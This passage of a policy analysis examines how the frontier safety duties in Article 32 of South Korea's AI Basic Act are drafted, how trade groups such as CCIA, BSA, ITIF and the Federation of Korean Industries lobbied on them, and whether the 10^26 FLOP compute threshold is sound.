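Article 32 only partly resembles Amodei's proposal. According to Newsis, he wanted outside evaluation and safety checks each time AI reaches a certain level of ability. Article 32 sets its threshold by compute instead, leaves the evaluation to the developer, and doesn't add duties as a system becomes more capable. The reporter acknowledged that the methods differ but saw the same underlying concern. The Newsis article also listed AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, among the new risks that Korea still had to deal with.

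서울신문 reported on 18 September that the minister had refused to slow development and that the ministry was revising its guidelines on high-impact AI, with a target date of January 2027. The revision covers how a company checks whether its system is high-impact and what it must then do. The newspaper linked this work to the slowdown debate but did not mention the frontier safety duties in Article 32. The ministry had consulted on the safety notice only weeks before, so it had not necessarily forgotten those duties. But the debate was about the most powerful systems, and the guidelines under revision deal with uses such as hiring and medical care, so the government's response did not centre on Article 32.

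The presidential AI committee took a similar line at a seminar on 1 October. It rejected a slowdown and proposed that Korea build its own frontier models while moving faster on verification and control, according to ETNews's *국가AI전략위 “AI 속도조절 없다”…역량 키우며 검증·통제 강화 제안* (2026). *AGI 향해 질주하는 AI…속도조절론 속 한국 해법은 '안전한 가속'* (정, 2026) calls this approach "safe acceleration" and suggests that the ability to evaluate and control AI might become a new basis for competition. If so, support for industry would also help safety work, because companies would invest in testing to meet buyers' demands and the state could fund it as industrial policy. But a state that builds frontier models may become less willing to lower a threshold that its own projects could one day cross.

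### Unclear words and the pull towards growth

The first argument that support for industry weakens the safety duties concerns how courts will interpret them. The decree leaves two of its three conditions, state-of-the-art technology and serious harm, open to judgement. Korean courts start with the wording of a provision and, where that is unclear, look at the purpose and structure of the statute. The argument is that, because the statute is mainly about support for industry, courts will tend to read unclear words in the way that burdens companies least.

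Whether Article 32 applies to a model could depend on whether the ministry assesses the model's danger before or after safeguards are added. Suppose a developer trains a model that can help a novice attack a power grid, then adds safeguards that block nearly all such requests. If the ministry assesses the danger without the safeguards, the model meets the harm condition and the developer must show that its safeguards work. If the ministry assesses the danger with them, it could accept the developer's claim that little risk remains and find that Article 32 does not apply. The developer would then be exempt without having to prove that its safeguards work, and the wording of the condition does not clearly rule out this reading.

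No Korean scholar or group among those discussed here has made this argument about Article 32. The nearest academic statements are more general. 양, writing about social security, finds that the Act leans towards industry. In *AI기본법에 따른 혁신과 규제 사이의 방향*, a paper for a free-market think tank, the economist 전수봉 (2025) reports a dispute over whether the Act gives more weight to promotion or regulation. He leaves the balance to be set in the subordinate rules and does not warn that safety would lose out.

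The purpose clause also supports this argument less than critics of the Act might assume, because it names human rights before competitiveness. In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English translation, the heading of the chapter that contains the AI Safety Institute pairs the two aims, covering both "sound development" and a foundation for trust.

A narrow reading of the safety duties need not result from the Act's support for industry. Korean courts generally interpret strictly any rule that lets an authority impose a burden on someone. A company contesting an order under Article 32 would benefit from that principle even if the Act contained no support for industry. Clearer conditions in the decree would do more for the safety duties than a different purpose clause. The ministry will also interpret the duties long before any court does, so its usual reading matters more than judicial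 doctrine.

### When a safeguard counts as a cost

The ministry calls its approach "minimum regulation". It said in January that the Act keeps duties and sanctions on AI companies to a minimum while providing broadly for industry promotion, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun. Yaera Jeon, a lawyer at the Korean firm D&A, saw the same approach in the draft decree of September 2025. In *A Closer Look At Korea's Foundational AI Act* (2025), Jeon called it promotion-first, but wrote that companies still had to comply with the safety requirements while the government held off on fines.

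The objection to this principle is that it puts the burden of proof only on officials who want stricter rules, who must show that those rules are necessary. That is manageable when the ministry can count past harms, such as patients injured by medical devices or applicants wrongly refused a loan. But there is almost no such record of people losing control of a very powerful system, so a rule meant to prevent it will always look hard to justify until something has gone wrong. The principle therefore makes the frontier safety duties harder to justify than the rules for hiring tools.

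This argument about Article 32 has no named author either. *저작권은 규제가 아닌 기본권, AI 행동계획이 놓친 헌법 질서* (2026), an opinion piece on copyright in Kyunghyang Shinmun, makes a related one. It objects that the government's AI action plan deals with authors' rights under the heading of regulatory innovation, as if constitutional rights were regulatory obstacles. It also criticizes the Act for only telling the government to make an effort to assess effects on basic rights. The piece concerns writers and performers, but its central point also applies to safety, since the label "regulation" already suggests that less would be better.

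Defenders of the ministry can stress the word "necessary" in its phrase "necessary minimum". The phrase can mean the least burdensome way to reach a chosen level of safety, which is a sensible aim for any regulator. Ryu compared the trust provisions to a car's brakes and argued that Korean companies need to be trustworthy to sell abroad, whatever the domestic rules. Park Jong-sung goes further in a newspaper column, *AI기본법 시행..."안전은 규제 아닌 무기"* (2026), arguing that strict food standards helped Korean food win trust abroad and that strict safety rules can do the same for Korean robots. On this view, safety duties help industry, so they fit naturally in a law that promotes it.

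Park was writing about robots and other physical machines, mostly as high-impact AI, and his reasoning fits them better. A hospital that buys a surgical robot cares whether it injures patients, so the maker of a safer robot can charge more. The dangers that Article 32 addresses fall largely on people who never bought the system. A developer that spends heavily on preventing loss of control protects the whole public, including its competitors' customers, and recovers little of the cost in sales. Markets reward this kind of safety too little, which is the usual reason for making it a legal duty. The think tank ITIF has the reverse worry, that the Act's rules will undermine its support for industry, and warns that combining them in one law magnifies both strengths and weaknesses.

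### A clause that might stand in for a stronger one

A weak safety clause could also do harm by reassuring people. Legislators who believe the law already covers dangerous AI may turn to other subjects. Officials can answer criticism by pointing to Article 32, and newspapers can report that Korea has dealt with the problem. The clause would then remove the political pressure that might have produced a real safeguard. This argument, too, has no identified proponent in the Korean debate.

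The "risk line" article of September 2026 shows how such reassurance could arise. A reader could easily conclude from it that Korea already has what Amodei was asking for, though it also warned that AI had moved faster than the law. Kim Sung-won's bill of August 2026 is evidence against such an effect. It would let the state designate and manage AI models that pose serious risks to national security or public safety. Article 32 had evidently not satisfied the bill's sponsors, and their description of the law suggests that they had overlooked it, in which case it couldn't have reassured them.

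In June a group led by Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party, the largest party, proposed rules under which companies would set the limits of an AI agent's authority in advance and manage the risks when it connects to outside systems. Demand for new safety law thus continued through the Act's first seven months. But these bills do not build on Article 32, and the Assembly could create a second set of rules for dangerous models alongside the first. The clause would then have failed in a different way, by not helping further legislation rather than by preventing it.

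A symbolic clause can reduce demand only if some demand already exists. Korean organisations that criticise AI policy have mostly worked on problems other than frontier safety, and even those problems have not attracted a mass movement. According to Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 2)*, many people enjoy the convenience of generative AI but know less about the systems used unseen in hiring, welfare and finance. The lack of an organised public for frontier safety matters for both views, because it makes it less likely that a separate frontier law would have passed and leaves the ministry with few outsiders urging it to make the existing duty stricter.

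### What the critics are talking about

Of the law's critics, Seungmin Helen Lee, a cyber risk specialist writing for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, most directly addresses high-performance AI. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) argues that the standard remains unclear and that the law's assessments, documents and reports deal with process but give little attention to whether the resulting systems are safe. This criticism fits Article 32 well, since a developer could file complete documents about a dangerous model. Lee also recommends higher penalties and a phased enforcement timetable instead of a longer grace period.

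Lee also reports a later warning by the National Human Rights Commission that the decree's lack of clarity would probably lead to regulatory gaps and loopholes. Lee does not connect the warning to Article 32 in particular, and the decree also governs high-impact AI and labelling, so the concern could apply to any of these. The Commission also objected to the earlier promotion bill, so it has consistently asked for rights protection in AI law, but this doesn't show that it has criticized the frontier safety duties.

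Korean civil society groups have focused on the people AI systems affect. Kim Ha-na, who chairs the digital information committee of the lawyers' group Minbyun, told Kyunghyang Shinmun that the Act gives affected people no rights and that it should ban some uses, as the EU does with systems that manipulate people subliminally. Such a ban would be stricter than anything in Article 32, but it would depend on how AI is used, not on how much computation went into it. In November 2026 Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, raised a related problem with high-impact AI and agents. According to ZDNet Korea, Kang said the Act offers too little to establish responsibility and compensate victims when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident.

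At a press conference on 8 January 2026, other groups criticised the government's wider strategy, saying that its draft national AI action plan, with 98 tasks, promoted industry without matching checks. Herald Business's *AI 속도전, 우려가 쏟아졌다* (2026) reports that the public had 20 days to comment on the draft, or 12 excluding weekends and holidays. Oh Byoung-il of the Digital Justice Network criticised introducing risky AI first and regulating it afterwards. Lee Jae-sung, a professor of AI at Chung-Ang University, accepted that Korea might have to move fast but wanted milestones and checks at each stage. His proposal resembles Amodei's checkpoints, though he was discussing the action plan and the conflict between AI development and personal data.

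Jang Yeo-kyung, who directs the Institute for Digital Rights, goes further in Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 3. The Dilemma of Civil Society)* (2026). She argues that AI policy is social policy first, because it concerns work, welfare and the distribution of power, and that treating it as industrial policy misses this. A coalition of civil society groups organised a forum called "Stop the runaway AI" for 6 November 2026. Its programme, in Digital Justice Network's *폭주하는 AI를 멈춰라* (2026), concerned public accountability and the rights of affected people rather than the loss of control its title might suggest. The organisers wanted to prevent industry and policy from deciding AI's direction alone.

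The objection closest to the debate on Kim's "starting point" comes from an article on military AI, OhmyNews's *누구를 위한 '국방인공지능기본법'인가* (2026), which also ran on the blog of People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy. The article opposes a defence AI bill sponsored by 33 members from both sides of the Assembly. It compares the bill to the AI Basic Act, as another law that stresses the benefits of technology and the growth of industry, and rejects the practice of legislating first and amending later. Its concern is autonomous weapons, but the complaint also directly challenges the protective view, because it treats the promise of later improvement as a habit of Korean lawmaking that leaves the hard questions unanswered.

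These critics, like those who think support for industry weakens the safety duties, believe that support comes first and protection second. But they don't provide evidence that this priority has weakened Article 32. A government could neglect the rights of job applicants and still be strict with the developers of the largest systems, especially if nearly all of those developers are foreign.

### What each view predicts

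Each view implies something about how the ministry and the Assembly will treat the duties, and evidence from five areas can test it.

| | If support protects the duties | If support weakens the duties |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | The decree and notice make Article 32 more specific, and concessions go mainly to duties that burden many firms | New conditions narrow Article 32, and the ministry leaves key terms vague or delays binding rules |
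| Coverage | The ministry applies the duties when a system first qualifies, and lowers the threshold if dangerous systems fall below it | The ministry reads the conditions so that no real system qualifies, or raises the threshold as systems approach it |
| Penalties | The grace period ends on schedule, and fines rise once firms have had time to adapt | The ministry extends the grace period, and fines stay too small to matter to a frontier developer |
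| Supervision | Good relations with industry bring the ministry better information, and it still issues corrective orders | The ministry advises companies but avoids orders against firms or projects that it supports |
| Amendment | The Assembly adds to Article 32, for example with outside testing or publication | Support measures pass quickly, while bills on dangerous systems stall or lighter duties replace existing ones |

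Much of what happened in the Act's first months is consistent with both views. If support for industry protects the safety duties, penalties should be light and few systems covered at the beginning, because the duty could pass only on those terms, whereas if it weakens them, this should be true at every stage. The events that can distinguish the two views are therefore the first system that clearly meets the conditions, the ministry's decision on the safety notice, and the end of the minimum grace period on 22 January 2027.

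The protective view also needs a time limit. Anyone can describe a weak law as a starting point for as long as it stays weak, and Kim gave no deadline for adding the missing parts. If the ministry leaves the notice in draft and extends the grace period without a timetable, the promise of later improvement will be much less credible.

A light safety duty does not prove that support for industry weakened it, because inexperience, uncertainty about the technology or pressure from abroad could have the same effect. The most useful comparison is between Article 32 and the Act's other rules. If the ministry eases the labelling and high-impact rules but keeps Article 32 intact, the article's narrow reach has probably protected it. If Article 32 is eased as much as the rules that affect 1,800 firms, its narrow reach gave it little protection.

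## Why industry groups call the duties premature or misdirected

Korean business groups began asking for changes to the AI Basic Act within a week of the Assembly's vote. On 31 December 2024, the research institute of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, whose members include Naver and Kakao, warned in a paper titled "Promotion Laws That Block Industry" that the Act could hold back the industry it promotes, according to Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*. The economist 전수봉 reported in March 2025 that firms welcomed clearer legal ground and the promised support, but feared that the vague definition of high-impact AI would cover too many of them.

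Since then, some groups have called the duties premature because companies or the rules were not ready. Others have called them misdirected because they burden the wrong companies or measure the wrong thing.

### The push for a three-year delay

At an Assembly hearing on 25 February 2025, the association's chairman, Park Seong-ho, asked for gradual regulation and a decree that clearly defined its targets. There was also a call at the hearing for a grace period of two to three years. Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* reported that industry's main concerns were high-impact AI, watermarks and the ministry's power to investigate.

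Two months later, Democratic Party legislators led by Hwang Jung-a turned the idea into a bill. The bill would have postponed Articles 31 to 35 for three years so that the country could focus on promoting its industry, according to MLex's *Lawmakers propose delaying regulation measures in South Korea AI law* (2025). Counted from the Act's starting date, the delay would have lasted until January 2029. The bill did not postpone Article 36, so a large foreign developer would still have had to appoint a representative in Korea, who would have had no safety results to submit during those three years.

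The sponsors' reasoning for a delay suited the labelling and high-impact rules, which affect many Korean firms, but applied poorly to the frontier safety duties in Article 32. By the ministry's count, no system met the conditions for those duties when the Act took effect, so postponing them would not have saved any Korean company immediate work. At most, a delay would have reassured a Korean laboratory that planned to train a very large model before 2029.

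The bill did not delay Articles 31 to 35, which took effect on 22 January 2026, more than seven months after Hwang's party had won the presidency. Companies received a grace period on fines instead.

### What the 98 percent measured

Startup Alliance, which began in 2014 with money from Naver, has made the case for small companies. On 3 December 2025 it published a survey of 101 AI start-ups, and newspapers were still repeating in January that 98 percent of them were unprepared for the Act. Two companies had a response plan and were acting on it, according to Asia Business Daily's *98% of AI Startups "Unprepared for AI Basic Act"*. Another 48.5 percent did not know the details and had not prepared, and an equal share knew the law but had not done enough. These groups add up to 97 percent, so the 98 percent figure must also include a company that gave some other answer.

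An earlier Startup Alliance report, from October 2025, describes an online survey of 101 AI start-ups about government AI policy, conducted from 10 to 19 September. The identical sample size suggests that both reports draw on the same survey. If so, the companies answered within two weeks of the ministry's first draft decree and four months before the Act took effect, when few firms of any size would have had a plan.

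The answers are more useful as a guide to what worried start-ups. When asked which provision would restrict companies most, 27.7 percent of respondents named the safety and reliability certification scheme, 23.8 percent dataset transparency, 17.8 percent the rules for identifying high-impact AI and 15.8 percent labelling. The Act supports certification but does not require it, although customers may come to expect a certificate. The frontier safety duties are not among these four provisions, and all the others together drew at most 15 percent of respondents.

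Startup Alliance's members build products on frontier models but do not train them. The group still asked the ministry to set the computing power standard by AI model. If the ministry counted compute for each system instead, a five-person firm whose chatbot ran on an American model might have to count that model's compute as its own. The guidelines address most of this concern, because they give the firm no duties under Article 32 unless it changes the system substantially.

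Small firms are also very far below the threshold. At 10^15 operations per second per chip, 10^26 FLOP takes about 28 million chip-hours. At a rental price of two dollars per chip-hour, that would cost about $56 million for the computation alone. A firm could also cross the threshold by adding to a model that is already close to it, like the customer in the earlier example who adds 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. On the same assumptions, that customer would spend about $8 million, far more than routine fine-tuning would cost.

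Start-ups had a stronger case about the volume of rules. One start-up's policy employee had 420 pages of subordinate rules and guidelines to review and could do almost nothing else, according to Asia Business Daily's *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?*. Other firms had no legal staff and were looking for lawyers. People in the industry feared that developers would treat their products as high-impact from the start to be safe. The text on high-performance AI adds to the work even for companies it will never affect, because they have to read it to learn that it doesn't apply to them.

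Lim Jung-wook, co-head of Startup Alliance, told Reuters when the Act took effect that founders felt some resentment at having to go first. That complaint was fair for high-impact AI, since the EU had not yet begun to apply its equivalent duties, but not for frontier AI. The EU's duties for the largest general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and California's frontier law since January 1, 2026.

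### The Federation's nineteen proposals

The Federation of Korean Industries (한국경제인협회) represents large companies, including some from the Samsung, SK, Hyundai and LG groups. SK and LG train large AI models. On 29 October 2026 the federation announced that it had sent the ministry 19 proposals collected from its members. According to 조, of the news agency Newspim, the proposals cover five areas: the Act's scope, notification and labelling, more specific rules for high-performance and high-impact AI, training data, and more predictability about future regulation.

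The Federation's top concern is AI for internal use. Many large companies build their own AI tools for staff and affiliates, and the Act is unclear on whether this makes them regulated AI businesses. Each affiliate in a conglomerate is a separate legal entity, so sharing a tool among them could look like providing a service. The Federation wants the ministry to treat internal tools differently from commercial services unless they are high-impact AI, and to count sharing among affiliates as internal use if the group meets security conditions.

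That request is reasonable for a tool that summarises meetings, but it could have an unintended effect on Article 32 because the exception described in press reports covers only high-impact AI. A developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and kept it for its own researchers could then argue that it was an internal tool. It is already doubtful whether the Act covers such models, and this change would make the gap explicit. The ministry could avoid that by adding high-performance AI to the exception.

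Other proposals concern how duties are divided between companies that develop AI and companies that use it. If one firm turns another's general office tool into high-impact AI, the Federation wants the firm that changed the use to manage the risk. It also wants to replace the duty to publish risk management measures online, because trade secrets leave little to publish, according to Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의* (2026). Developers would instead have to give their customers the information on risks, explanations and user protection, which they now need only make an effort to provide.

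This business group is asking for a stricter duty because its members include many Korean companies that buy models from abroad and are responsible for products whose inner workings they cannot see. The same proposal would help with Article 32, where a customer who pushes a model over the threshold needs the original developer's test results. However, people affected by a high-impact system would lose the published summary.

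The Federation also wants a narrower definition of generative AI, so that systems that calculate a score or probability do not need labels. For drug companies, it asks the ministry to state that tools for predicting toxicity before human trials are not high-impact AI, and to open a single office where firms can get the views of the health authorities.

In the two press accounts, the Federation's only specific request on high-performance AI is that the ministry act faster. The ministry published a draft notice on high-impact AI for comment in March and the safety notice for high-performance AI in July. It had adopted neither by the end of October, and the Federation complained that companies could not know what to prepare. Neither account mentions a request to raise the compute threshold or lighten the duties in Article 32.

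### The case against counting computation

The strongest objections to the threshold came from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a Washington trade body whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. In its comments on the draft decree in autumn 2025, CCIA called the requirements for the largest systems "not onerous" and in line with what companies already did voluntarily, but it objected to which companies would have to meet them.

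CCIA's example was DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that it considered comparable to models Korea would regulate, but that would escape the duties because its developer used so little computation to train it. A common estimate of training computation supports the claim that the model falls below the threshold. The estimate multiplies six operations by the number of active parameters and the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of the threshold. The claim that DeepSeek-V3 is comparable to regulated models is harder to check, because CCIA did not name one.

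The usual defense of the compute threshold is that it is only a first filter, but the decree's other two conditions can only remove harmless models that pass it, not add models below it like the one in the DeepSeek example. To cover such a model, the ministry would need a lower threshold or a power to designate dangerous models below it, like the one the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission. CCIA's best argument therefore supports regulating more models, although its members would gain most from regulating fewer.

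CCIA wanted the ministry to drop the compute threshold and assess systems by their capabilities. It also warned that the threshold would apply mainly to American companies and spare their Korean and Chinese competitors, which could breach Korea's promises of equal treatment under WTO rules and its free trade agreement with the United States. The threshold takes no account of nationality. A capability test would probably cover much the same American companies and a few Chinese ones, so it would weaken the trade complaint, but the American companies would still bear the duties.

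As a fallback, CCIA asked the ministry to apply the threshold to models, review it periodically and write all three conditions into the decree instead of leaving them to guidelines. The final decree contains all three. CCIA also wanted to exclude every fine-tuned model derived from a base model above the threshold. This exclusion was meant to protect companies that adapt someone else's model, but the proposed wording also covered the original developer. Developers nearly always fine-tune their own base models before release, so on a literal reading the duties would have covered the raw model and missed the product that people use. Limiting the exclusion to changes made by other companies would have solved this.

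ITIF, which receives money from technology companies and foundations, also wants to replace the compute threshold with tests that the AI Safety Institute would run after models are released. This would require amending Article 12. The Institute would focus on models used in high-impact sectors, monitor failures and publish its findings.

Publication would improve on the present law, but the developer would no longer have a legal duty to look for dangers before release. ITIF also wants to require a Korean representative only from foreign companies whose systems are high-impact. A foreign developer of a very powerful general model might then have no duty to assess it and no one in Seoul to answer questions about it.

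The two proposals could work better alongside the threshold than in place of it. Compute could decide which developers must test before release, while the Institute could examine any model that reaches the market, including efficient ones such as DeepSeek-V3. ITIF's evidence shows that compute is an incomplete trigger, but it doesn't show that compute is useless as one.

### Waiting for the review

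BSA's members are mostly American but do not include Google, Anthropic or Meta, so it represents only some of the developers that Article 32 might affect. In October 2025, BSA praised the Act as important progress but reported fears that its duties would deter innovation and investment. By December, in comments on the updated draft decree (2025), it was asking the ministry to suspend obligations on businesses altogether.

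In August 2026, BSA called further binding rules "premature" in its *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act*, partly because the ministry's study group had not finished its work. BSA also argued that companies would build documentation and reporting procedures that the ministry might soon make obsolete, and that the notice would add another layer of rules without stating how it relates to the existing guidelines.

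The complaint about layers is fair, and the ministry could address it by stating which document prevails. The argument that the rules may be revised would count against any rule on a fast-moving technology, and the study group has no announced date for finishing its work. If the rules did change, a company that already assesses its models, as CCIA says the industry does, would have wasted little effort by writing down the results.

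BSA wants the ministry to hold the notice back until the review ends, while the Federation wants it finished quickly. Their members' positions help explain the difference. Korean companies mostly need to know whether Article 32 applies to them, and nearly all would learn from a final text that it does not. Companies that do train models of this size would face enforceable deadlines once the text is final.

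BSA's proposals would also narrow the duty by limiting incident reporting to specified harms such as death, serious injury or major property damage. BSA cites California's law as an example of precise drafting, but BSA's list omits models deceiving their developers, which that law covers.

### Sorting the demands by target

The main groups asked for the following changes.

| Group | Labelling | High-impact AI | High-performance AI |
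|---|---|---|---|
| Startup Alliance | Vary the duty by medium and level of risk | Concrete criteria and realistic procedures | Measure compute by model |
| Federation of Korean Industries | Narrow the definition of generative AI | Put the duty on the firm that changes the use; exempt research tools | Finish the safety notice quickly |
| BSA | Exclude minor modifications | Apply the duties to systems, not models | Postpone the notice; apply the duties to models; narrow incident reporting |
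| CCIA | Put the duty on deployers; accept compliance with foreign rules | Cover only intended uses; confirm clear cases faster | Drop compute, or exclude fine-tuned models |
| ITIF | Remove mandatory labels | Replace paperwork with measurable outcomes | Drop compute; test systems after release |

BSA made its requests on labelling and high-impact AI in its October 2025 submission. Every group has an entry in the last column, but there the Korean groups ask only for a clearer measure and a final text. The demands to remove, postpone or narrow the frontier safety duties come from groups that are based in Washington or have mostly American members.

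The practical questions companies send to the ministry's support desk offer a check on this. By September 2026 the desk had received 461 online consultations, according to ETNews's *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (2026). Of these, 212 (46 percent) concerned transparency and 117 (25 percent) concerned whether a system was high-impact. ETNews gives no figure for high-performance AI, but the number cannot exceed 117 because high-impact AI was the second most common subject.

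Many callers were confused about invisible watermarks. The guidelines let a company use them in place of a visible label, but it must also tell users at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content. One lawyer told ETNews that it would be more efficient to give this duty to the model's developer, who has the technical means to add the marks. Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, wanted the "significant impact" that makes a system high-impact to be defined in a statute or decree instead of a notice. His reasoning also applies to Article 32, since the decree doesn't define that article's condition of serious harm.

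Korean business has larger concerns than the Act's safety duties. The Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' body, sent the government 112 proposals on regulation in July 2026. 권 reports in *경총 “AI·로봇 혁신 막는 낡은 규제 112건 손질해야”* that its AI requests dealt with copyright in training data, the use of unaltered video and voice recordings, and electricity for data centres, and mentions none about the AI Basic Act. 류 (2026) reports in *경제계 “피지컬 AI 지원법 연내 통과 시급”…내년 AI 정책과제 11건 건의* that in October the Federation of Korean Industries put a new law to support physical AI, such as robots and self-driving vehicles, first among its legislative requests on AI for 2027.

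However, the support desk counts questions, so it doesn't measure opposition, and frontier developers with their own lawyers have little reason to use an online form. They can work through trade bodies instead. BSA's seven-page submission of August 2026 was entirely about Article 32.

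## What changed while the enforcement decree was drafted

Business groups sent the ministry many of their requests while it was still writing the enforcement decree. The successive drafts show that it adopted very few of those about frontier safety duties. The ministry had already narrowed Article 32 in the first text it published, and it changed the article's scope very little after that.

### From the Act to the final decree

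In the translation that CCIA used, the duties in Article 32(1) concern AI systems whose cumulative computation for learning is "at least the standard prescribed by Presidential Decree". On a plain reading, the Act contains a single test and leaves the number to the decree.

Lee recounts that the ministry planned to publish a draft decree by the end of June 2025 but missed that date. Koreans had elected a new president on 3 June, and the change of government may have delayed the draft by some weeks. On 8 September the ministry presented its first draft, with 34 provisions, to the presidential AI committee. By then the ministry had held more than 70 rounds of consultation with industry, academics, civil society and other ministries, according to an analysis by the Korean law firm Lee & Ko in Chambers (2025).

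Two draft notices and five draft guidelines followed on 17 September, along with a public opinion survey on the whole set. These dates come from the Ministry of Science and ICT's press release *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but Baker Botts dates the entire package to 8 September.

Lee & Ko expected the formal procedure to start in October and finish in December. It started on 12 November, when the ministry opened a 40-day public comment period, according to Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment Until December*. The period closed on 22 December and the president signed the decree on 21 January 2026. Officials therefore had 30 days to read the comments, revise the text and take it through the Cabinet. The ministry accepted comments on the notices and guidelines until 21 January, one day before it published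 the guidelines, so comments sent at the end of that period almost certainly came too late to change them.

### The definition, version by version

| | Act, January 2025 | First draft, September 2025 | Formal draft, November 2025 | Final decree, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute figure | Left to the decree | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Further conditions | None | Left to a notice, whose draft required state-of-the-art technology and a risk of wide, serious harm | Still left to the notice | Both in the decree |
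| Power to cover a system below the figure | None | None in the decree | None | None |

The compute threshold stayed at 10^26 FLOP throughout the drafting. The largest change in scope came between the first two columns, when the ministry replaced one test with three. Under the September draft, a system had to reach the threshold and also meet criteria that the minister would publish, taking account of technological progress and the degree of risk. The extra conditions can only narrow the group of systems the Act describes.

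It is debatable whether the Act allowed this. The ministry can argue that a "standard" may have several parts, and that the Assembly wanted officials to adapt it to the technology. But the words "at least" fit a number much better than a judgement about harm, and Article 32 mentions only computation. A court that took the narrower view would strike out the two extra conditions and leave the figure, which would widen the duty, so no developer has a reason to ask for that ruling.

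In the English version of its November summary, the Ministry of Science and ICT wrote that risk factors could be added "even when meeting this threshold". This covers only systems that have already reached 10^26 FLOP, so any added factor is a further condition a system must meet before the duty applies. The wording is easy to misread as a power to extend the duty.

The drafts probably never included a power to designate dangerous systems below the compute threshold, so the ministry had none to drop. Baker Botts suggested otherwise when it wrote that the September notice covered systems "otherwise designated" as high-risk, but this was probably a loose paraphrase. Earlier in the same article, it described the compute threshold and the risk criteria as working together. The draft decree also joined them with "and", and a notice cannot cover more than the decree that authorises it.

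The two extra conditions moved from the notice to the decree. On 22 December 2025, BSA (2025) placed them in Article 3(2) of the draft safety notice. By August 2026, BSA (2026) attributed all three conditions to the decree and described Article 3(2) of the new draft notice as the rule for counting training compute. The ministry evidently removed the old provision and reused its number. Since the formal comment period closed on the day of BSA's first submission, the move probably happened in the final 30 days.

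While the conditions were in a notice, the minister could have softened or deleted them acting alone. Now the Cabinet has to consider any amendment and the president has to issue it. This gives companies more certainty, but a future minister who thinks the harm condition exempts too many systems would have to go through a longer process to remove it.

BSA's quotation from the 2025 draft also helps clarify "state-of-the-art". The draft's test was whether a system used the most advanced of the AI technologies that AI systems currently use. Because this compares a system with others that exist at the time, the duties can stop applying to it as technology advances.

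### Two drafts of the safety notice

The ministry had not adopted a final safety notice by the end of October 2026, so only the two drafts can be compared. The 2026 draft is stricter than the earlier one in some respects and looser in others. For example, the deadline for reporting incidents was originally seven days, but the January guidelines cut it to 24 hours and the 2026 draft kept that limit.

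The yearly filing in the 2025 draft seems to have been dropped. Eichen does not list it for the January guidelines, and BSA does not mention it in its 2026 comments, although it objected to each of the other deadlines it found too short. If so, a developer whose model causes no incident and shows no new risk files only once. An annual report would have given the ministry a regular chance to ask whether anything had changed.

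The 2025 guidelines offered non-binding ways of measuring compute. The 2026 draft notice would make part of the method binding, including the exclusion of computation that did not substantially improve performance. CCIA had urged the ministry to follow approaches with broad industry support, and pointed to a brief on measuring training compute by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. The exclusion suits those developers, but the only evidence so far linking it to CCIA's advice is the timing.

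### The reasons for 10^26

The Ministry of Science and ICT gave its reasons in one sentence and a footnote of a release dated 12 November 2025. The sentence cites advances in AI technology and overseas regulatory trends, "such as the U.S. 10 to the 26th power standard". The footnote lists the EU's 10^25 and the 10^26 in California's frontier law. The release contains no analysis of which dangers appear at which scale.

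When the ministry adopted the American standard in its first draft on 8 September 2025, it was following a federal order that was no longer in force and bills that had not yet become law. President Trump had revoked the order, which contained the figure, on 20 January, one day before Korea promulgated its Act. California's governor signed the state's law on 29 September, so the reference to US practice had a firmer basis by November.

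Korea also adopted only part of the American standard. It did not copy the federal order's second, much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which was included because a fairly small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. Korea uses the American figure for its own threshold, but its test is narrower because a model must also be state-of-the-art and likely to cause serious harm. The American rules define a frontier model without those conditions.

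In January 2026 vice-minister Ryu Je-myung added a different reason. According to ZDNet Korea, he said the safety duty prepares for the sudden arrival of superintelligent AI. He said that the leading companies had not yet reached it and that no superintelligent AI of around 10^26 FLOP existed, but that it could become real at any time because the technology moves so fast.

Ryu treats 10^26 FLOP as a marker of superintelligence, but nothing in the foreign rules supports that. California's legislators wrote their law for ordinary commercial models that companies were already building or planning. A firm can also use 10^26 FLOP to train a mediocre model, so a compute threshold was a poor way to catch only superintelligence. If the ministry wanted to follow California, superintelligence was the wrong explanation for the threshold.

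### What the European figure would have changed

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have made the duty relevant to far more developers. On the same assumptions about chips and rental prices as before, reaching the threshold would cost about $5.6 million instead of $56 million. A well-funded Korean company could afford that, whereas the higher threshold mostly affects a few foreign laboratories.

DeepSeek-V3 took only about a third of the computation specified by the lower European threshold, so adopting that threshold without the Commission's power to designate models would still have left a gap below it.

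A European provider above the threshold has duties by default, whereas a Korean developer has none until someone shows that its system also meets the other two conditions. Many more models would have met a Korean threshold of 10^25, but the ministry could still have interpreted the other conditions so that few or none qualified.

There is a fair argument for the higher threshold in the rule on modified systems. If a small company took a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and added 1.5 × 10^24, a threshold of 10^25 would make it responsible for the whole system after it spent about $0.8 million on computation, which many Korean firms could afford. The ministry could have protected these firms by limiting what a modifying company has to assess, but in 2025 a high threshold was easier.

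The lower threshold would also have let ministry officials read real filings during the grace period, learn what a good risk assessment looks like and correct the forms before the stakes rose. CCIA itself called the requirements "not onerous", which weakens the case that sparing companies in the 10^25 range was worth losing that experience.

### Which requests match the text

Several groups asked for changes to the rules on high-performance AI in autumn 2025, and the later texts can be set beside their requests.

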